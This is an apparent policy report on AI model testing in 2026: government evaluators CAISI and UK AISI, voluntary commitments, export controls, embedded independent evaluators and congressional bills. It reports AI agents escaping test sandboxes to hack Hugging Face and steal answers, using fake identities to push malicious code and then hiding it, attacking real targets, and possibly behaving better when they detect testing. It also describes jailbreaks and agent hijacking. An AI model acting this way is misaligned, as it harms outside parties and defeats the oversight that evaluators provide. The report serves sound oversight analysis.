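CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it has repeatedly tested such models. This is the best answer to the complaint that developers who stay out of the agreements escape scrutiny. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

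The later evaluations of Chinese models show how quickly the center can now work:

| Model | Weights public | Results published | Main cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 39% of the same challenges |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best US models |
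| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, were switched off so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

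Independent tests can produce very different results from a developer's own. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two relied on material that was not public, so a developer could hardly have trained its model on the answers. CAISI had also committed to its tests beforehand, which kept it from picking those that made DeepSeek look bad.

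To combine such different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its capability. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then converts capability into points, where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

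The eight-month lag is an overall figure, and the gap can differ greatly between subjects. V4 Pro scored 97% on one of the mathematics tests, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The lag could therefore be much shorter in the skill an attacker needs.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used published tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits as part of a technical task with no openly malicious purpose. These results probably overstate how much protection the safeguards provide, because CAISI tested the model with its built-in refusals intact, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

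When a developer has no testing agreement and releases a closed model, evaluators can test only the public version, with its safeguards on, so they learn less. But the developer can still act on what they find by adding a filter, banning a user or withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did worldwide in June.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, because copies may be running on private systems that no one can monitor, as UK AISI points out. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 31 days after the model's release. Even if it had found a serious problem on the second day, Z.ai could not have recalled the copies.

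Governments may be able to partly get around this by testing an outsider's model before its weights are published, a step that can't be undone. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the weights were due. The evaluators had no publicly known agreement with Moonshot.

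The testers could run only a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. In the other test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

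The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But they had no power to make Moonshot wait. Even if the results had been much worse, they could only have warned people who run vulnerable systems and hoped that Moonshot changed its plans.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 gave evaluators a similar chance to test the model first, but CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out. Staged release could become a useful habit even among developers that will never sign an American agreement. It would help most if they announced the weights' release date well in advance and gave evaluators full access in the meantime.

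### When one untested model is enough

How much damage the gaps do depends on whether a person who wants to cause harm can simply switch models.

Suppose six equally popular models each cause ten serious accidents a year, and testing prevents half of a model's accidents. Testing five of the six cuts the total from 60 to 35. The untested model still causes ten accidents a year, but that doesn't reduce the benefit of testing the others.

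Many of the problems evaluators look for are like this. For instance, CAISI checks whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. If a developer fixes that weakness, its own customers are safer whatever other companies do. The same goes for agents that break into other companies' systems by mistake. Testing OpenAI's models therefore reduces the risk from those models even if Meta stays out.

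Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker can choose which model to use. If one of the six is as capable as the others but has weak safeguards, a criminal group that wants to write malicious software can use that one, and testing the other five prevents none of the group's attacks. Synthetic DNA presents the same problem, since a buyer turned away by a careful supplier can go to a careless one.

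Developers that are truly outside government testing are usually less capable than the leaders, at least for a while, so testing keeps part of its benefit. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The estimate comes from a limited set of tasks, and UK AISI cautioned that it did not show whether open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

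Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular was somewhat less impressed. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

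A head start of a few months can help defenders considerably. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic decided on that restricted release itself, so the result didn't come from government testing, but the June executive order's "trusted partners" are supposed to get the same kind of head start. Testing the leading models therefore has some value against cyberattacks, even when an untested equivalent will follow.

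A few months would help much less against biological misuse. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. In CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy. If an open-weight model ever gives reliable help with making a pathogen, safeguards on the tested models will do little to stop someone who has already downloaded the open-weight model.

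## How much do participating AI developers let government evaluators see and change?

Testing the leading models is useful only if evaluators see enough of each model to find its dangers and the developer acts on what they find. A company could sign an agreement, hand over a nearly finished model for a couple of days and launch on schedule regardless of what the evaluators found. It would still count as a participant, like the members of Responsible Care and the Climate Challenge that joined without changing their practices.

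### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are older than the testing agreements, so companies have had time to keep them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that accepted the commitments. Seven accepted in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

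The eight commitments were too vague to grade directly, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no items that kept the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three items covering cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

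A company earned a point only if documents it published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. News reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
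| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |
| Average of all 16 | | 53.3% |

Early signers did better, as they had in the Climate Challenge. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Some of the later signers also develop few models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

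The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.) They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy can't easily explain that low score, since people have to know about a bounty to respond to it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it by signing memoranda of understanding that allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test their models. A company that signed the same memorandum but shared nothing would also have earned the point.

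A company could score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some had decent reasons not to publish, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. The scores are therefore a better guide to what companies can show than to what they do. They can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it.

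### Early disputes over access

Britain's institute struggled at first to get the access that developers had seemed to offer at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it test models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The summit had established the principle of testing, but not what developers should hand over or when.

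Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, so the early trouble may have been partly about working out practical details. OpenAI did the same later that year.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5.

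Google's answer left open whether those checks came before the public could use the model, which was the main issue in the complaint. If a company can release a model to the public as "experimental" and formally launch it later, it can truthfully say that testers saw the model before launch, even though anyone could already have misused it.

### What evaluators found and what companies fixed

In late 2024, the two institutes published their first joint tests, which they had run on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before each was released. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Publicly known tricks usually got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards. In both reports, the institutes warned that they had limited time and resources for testing.

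Those reports named the models, described the tests and gave scores. NIST's 2026 announcement gives a much larger total, more than 40 evaluations, but that includes follow-up assessments of released models, and the announcement does not specify how many evaluations took place before release.

Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 provide better evidence that testing changes products. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user was logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

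CAISI found these flaws in the released product after OpenAI's own testing had evidently missed them. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the system worked, so the agreement deserves some credit for the repair, although it came after launch.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous biological requests. The testers found ways to disguise requests, for example with ciphers, and one of these attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing that one weakness. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on similar weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

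Both companies chose to publish these accounts, which reflect well on them. A company would be much less likely to blog about a finding it had ignored. The cases show that government evaluators can find serious flaws and get them fixed, but not how often that happens.

When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final set worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before anyone outside the company had checked the final safeguards.

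None of these accounts describes a company delaying a launch because of a government test. Companies seldom announce launch dates far in advance, so outsiders would have trouble telling a launch postponed by two weeks from one that was on schedule. Developers have held models back for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a government finding could have influenced a decision like that without anyone mentioning it.

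### The 19 unauthorized actions

UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, in which models acted against real people and organizations, are the most fully documented government evaluation of signatories' models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise by seven models. Agents took unauthorized actions on the open internet in ten runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and nine of Mythos 5's 43. These proportions are not reliable rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

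In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

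The report openly describes UK AISI's own mistakes. The agents had open internet access and were not told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The activity began on 25 July, but UK AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions.

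UK AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was not ready to resume most of its work until the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. For about two months, one of the world's two main government evaluators could not run its most demanding cyber tests on any developer's models.

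UK AISI and Anthropic also investigated the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

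Anthropic considered its own model's behavior severe, according to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are quicker to realize they are being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear outside the test.

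This episode is good evidence that UK AISI had real access and that the developers wanted more than the appearance of being tested. UK AISI could switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, run a model dozens of times and, a week after discovering the problem, publish a report that embarrassed two of its partners. Neither company broke off cooperation. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with UK AISI on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

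Access also needs careful planning. A source told Axios that in separate incidents involving the private testing company Irregular, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of tests with internet access. When an agreement describes access only in general terms, the parties have to settle such details for each test.

### Little time and a moving target

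Evaluators with full access can still learn little if they get the model too late. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, complained that it had less time to test them than it had for the earlier o1. It warned that its results might be less complete, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Government evaluators also have to work within developers' launch dates.

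Testing time matters most for catching rare behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, independently of other runs. In 43 runs, the number Mythos 5 had, evaluators would have only a 35% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99⁴³). They would need about 300 runs to raise the chance to 95%. Long exercises take hours and a lot of computing power, so an evaluator with a few days may well miss something that happens regularly once millions of people use the model.

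Evaluators also face a trade-off between testing early versions and nearly finished ones, but OpenAI apparently gave outside testers of o3 both. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among its testing partners and said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints (snapshots of a model during development) and the final launch candidates.

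That is better than submitting only a nearly finished model, which officials reportedly encouraged companies to do in August 2026. But the briefings left companies free to share earlier versions with CAISI under their separate agreements.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House kept the text of the August framework private and would not say which companies had seen it or when they would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Nolan reports that the group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, saying that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only the technology companies know what is in it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

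The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government quickly handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, and Protect Democracy shared them with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

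It is reasonable to keep some details of the testing secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and descriptions of the hardest cyber tests might help attackers. But these reasons don't apply to the basic procedure. Publishing which office receives a model, how many days it has to test the model and whether the company must reply to its findings wouldn't help developers cheat or help attackers.

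Because the terms of the August framework are secret, developers can easily comply in name only. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a developer has fallen short of them.

### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI's position also became less secure in 2026. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent leader since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

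The same report, published in November, cites two former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The change may have begun earlier. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, the Commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. That would be shortly before NIST announced the May agreements.

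Some observers think closer ties with the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. They have a point, because CAISI can't stop a release, whereas the White House has restricted access to a developer's models.

The critics fear that officials could soften or bury a finding to help the industry. The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so an alarming result about a leading American model would be awkward for it. An administration that has praised a company's products might prefer not to hear about their faults, unlike the insurers and company boards that act on the nuclear institute's grades.

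Outsiders would be more likely to notice interference if CAISI published regularly, but ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, but that model came from a Chinese company without an agreement, so publishing the results did not test CAISI's independence from American developers or their willingness to accept criticism.

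CAISI's budget also limits it. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. Even if developers offered unlimited access, CAISI might not have the staff to use it.

### Independent evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have recently given private evaluators more access than they are publicly known to have given governments. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Meta took part without a CAISI agreement. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

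The companies had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed, which could have made the report worthless. METR dealt with this by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had not left out anything important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether the companies removed the worst findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team much the same access as its own employees have. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company expects of such evaluators,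 including that they hold no shares in it. Anthropic's other evaluators, among them SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar employee-level access on 12 September. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the program fell short of Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described it as much more restrictive.

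Two of the partners published their terms. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against the people who control them, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains what Apollo may look at. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter and narrower exercise.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
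| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | Limited to OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Public reports, and the right to describe the limits on its work | Findings for the company and the public |
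| Company's control | Can require some redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Apollo soon used its right to describe the limits on its work. In early December it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This reflects poorly on OpenAI's openness, but it also shows that the disclosure term works. CAISI has announced no arrangement under which the public would learn if it had the same difficulty with a developer.

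Embedded evaluators can also examine models while a company is still using them only internally. But they lack the classified knowledge that government testers bring to questions about weapons. The company picks the evaluators, sets the scope of their work and can decline to renew the arrangement, so those who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism.

### Signs of real participation

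Some kinds of evidence would be harder to produce for show than a signature or a count of evaluations:

- Dates of access. A developer that regularly submits models weeks before launch gives evaluators a chance to find something, and one that submits them two days before does not. The share of its major models that it submits matters as much.
- Condition of the model. Switching off safeguards, showing the model's reasoning and allowing hundreds of runs all cost the developer something and expose it to embarrassment.
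- A second test after repairs. With GPT-5.5, UK AISI found the flaw but could not check the final fix. A company that wanted to know whether the repair worked would arrange another test before launch.
- Launches that change. Delaying or restricting a profitable model because of a government finding is expensive, so few companies would do it merely for appearances.
- Freedom to complain. If evaluators can say publicly that a company limited their work, their silence starts to mean something.

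Some developers would fail one of these tests for innocent reasons. A company whose models are safe may never have to delay a launch, and a small model may need only a few days of testing. A pattern over several releases would be more informative than a single release, especially if one was rushed because a rival had just released something better.

CAISI could make the first two signs visible without revealing anything dangerous by publishing, perhaps six months late, the name of each model it tested, the date it received the model, whether the safeguards were on, and the release date. Developers that submit their models early would have little to lose from such a list, and a developer's objection to it would also be informative.

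## Are the AI testing agreements turning into compulsory rules?

In early December 2026, no American law required a developer to submit a model for government testing. But in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. Members of Congress had also proposed three bills that would let officials block a release. Developers were therefore under much more pressure to cooperate than when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024.

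### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards yet, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private testers tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

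On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter using export control powers to order it to cut off both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

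The letter did not explain the national security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so Amazon or a rival could have checked these results.

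The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them.

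Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is striking because the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June says its testing provisions authorize no licensing or preclearance requirement. The Commerce Department did not need those provisions because it already had export control powers.

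The government treated OpenAI similarly, but less severely. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default. That spring the White House had also asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access to an earlier Mythos model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

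### Is participation still voluntary?

A developer can still legally refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI, or sign one and withhold a model, but it now has to consider what else the government might do. OpenAI received its request about two weeks after the government had taken a rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to agree whatever it thought of the request.

The June order was a weaker reason to sign a testing agreement because Anthropic had already signed one. A threat encourages a company to sign only to the extent that signing makes the threat less likely to be carried out.

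Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forced withdrawal would cost a developer 20 and taking part in testing costs it 4. If the chance of a withdrawal is 30% with or without testing, the developer spends 4 and gains nothing. If testing cuts the chance to 20%, it saves the developer an expected 2, which is less than the 4 it costs. If testing cuts the chance to 5%, it saves an expected 5 and is worth the cost.

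Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is closest to the truth. CAISI's familiarity with the safeguards may have helped Anthropic get Fable 5 back on sale sooner. Good relations with the government probably helped too. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of Claude, but by late June an administration source told Axios that the company "has worked positively with the government". Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating after an order gets a model back on sale, even if cooperating beforehand doesn't prevent the order.

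After the order, Anthropic offered the government more than it had publicly offered before. It promised expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and said its staff would work alongside the evaluators. It also promised computing power for government testing and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Lutnick reportedly records Anthropic's agreement to collaborate on future releases.

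This fits Segerson and Miceli's conclusion that a stronger threat usually leads to a stricter agreement. But it is only one case, and Anthropic says some of the commitments reflect nearly two years of earlier work with the government.

The closest older example of this mixture is the FDA's consultations on engineered crops. Developers don't have to consult the FDA, but they know that it can take unsafe food off the market and roughly what would make it do so. AI developers have no such guidance, so they can't tell how much testing would prevent an order to withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that treating every narrow jailbreak as a reason to withdraw a model would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and Axios described the regulatory environment as ad hoc.

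Export controls also work best against companies that run their models on their own servers. Anthropic could obey the order within hours because every user had to go through its systems. The government could not have enforced such an order on a model whose weights were already public, so it can use its strongest informal power mainly against the closed developers that already take part in testing.

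### The breaches that became public in July

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. A few days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. OpenAI had been running internal cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with their guardrails removed. Instead of solving one of the tests, the models escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They were active on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also broke into other companies.

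Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations, starting as early as April. One of those models had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Meta disclosed its own incident in early August, the same week UK AISI reported the 19 unauthorized actions in its tests.

The known damage was limited, far less than at Three Mile Island or Bhopal. These disclosures were shocking because nobody had told the models to attack these targets and the companies were slow to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

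Legislators also used the incidents as arguments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, cited researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But the push for a law had begun before the breaches, with a draft bill that two members of the House circulated in early June, and the Senate negotiations in September covered much more than escaped models. The incidents probably made stricter versions of the law easier to propose.

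They also changed what a useful law would have to cover. These models did their damage during tests, including some run by outside evaluators. A compulsory test shortly before release would not have prevented that damage, and more testing in badly secured environments could cause more of it.

### The White House accord

The companies' most visible response was the accord they signed at a White House lunch on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly came up with it after talking to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, and sent a draft to other executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes a one-page text that asks for four layers of control:

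- technical safety controls;
- an internal team that monitors model safety;
- an external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews compliance.

The accord set no penalty and no timeline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The dates came in early December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

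None of this involves government testing. A company hires its own auditor and could meet every deadline without letting CAISI see a model. Meta was reportedly the accord's chief architect but has no announced agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has an agreement but stayed out of the accord. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who submits models to the government.

The accord could still affect whether testing becomes compulsory. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programs made people less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, especially when the whole industry joined. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could join. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models before release on the same day the companies signed the accord, but the timing doesn't show that the accord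 contributed to the bill's failure. The accord clearly hasn't satisfied Congress so far, because members proposed stronger bills within ten weeks.

### The bills in Congress

The proposals became stricter during the year. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

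Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It applied to any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). Developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months had extra duties. The sponsors argued that tying those duties to spending would spare smaller companies needless paperwork. The government could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

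In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

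| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Schiff |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers, above 10²⁶ operations in the July version | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
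| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Set by the government | Approval needed for each advanced model |
| Blocking a release | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once | Yes, because a model needs approval before release |
| Stage | Revised bill, with no Republican formally on it | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | Introduced on 3 December |

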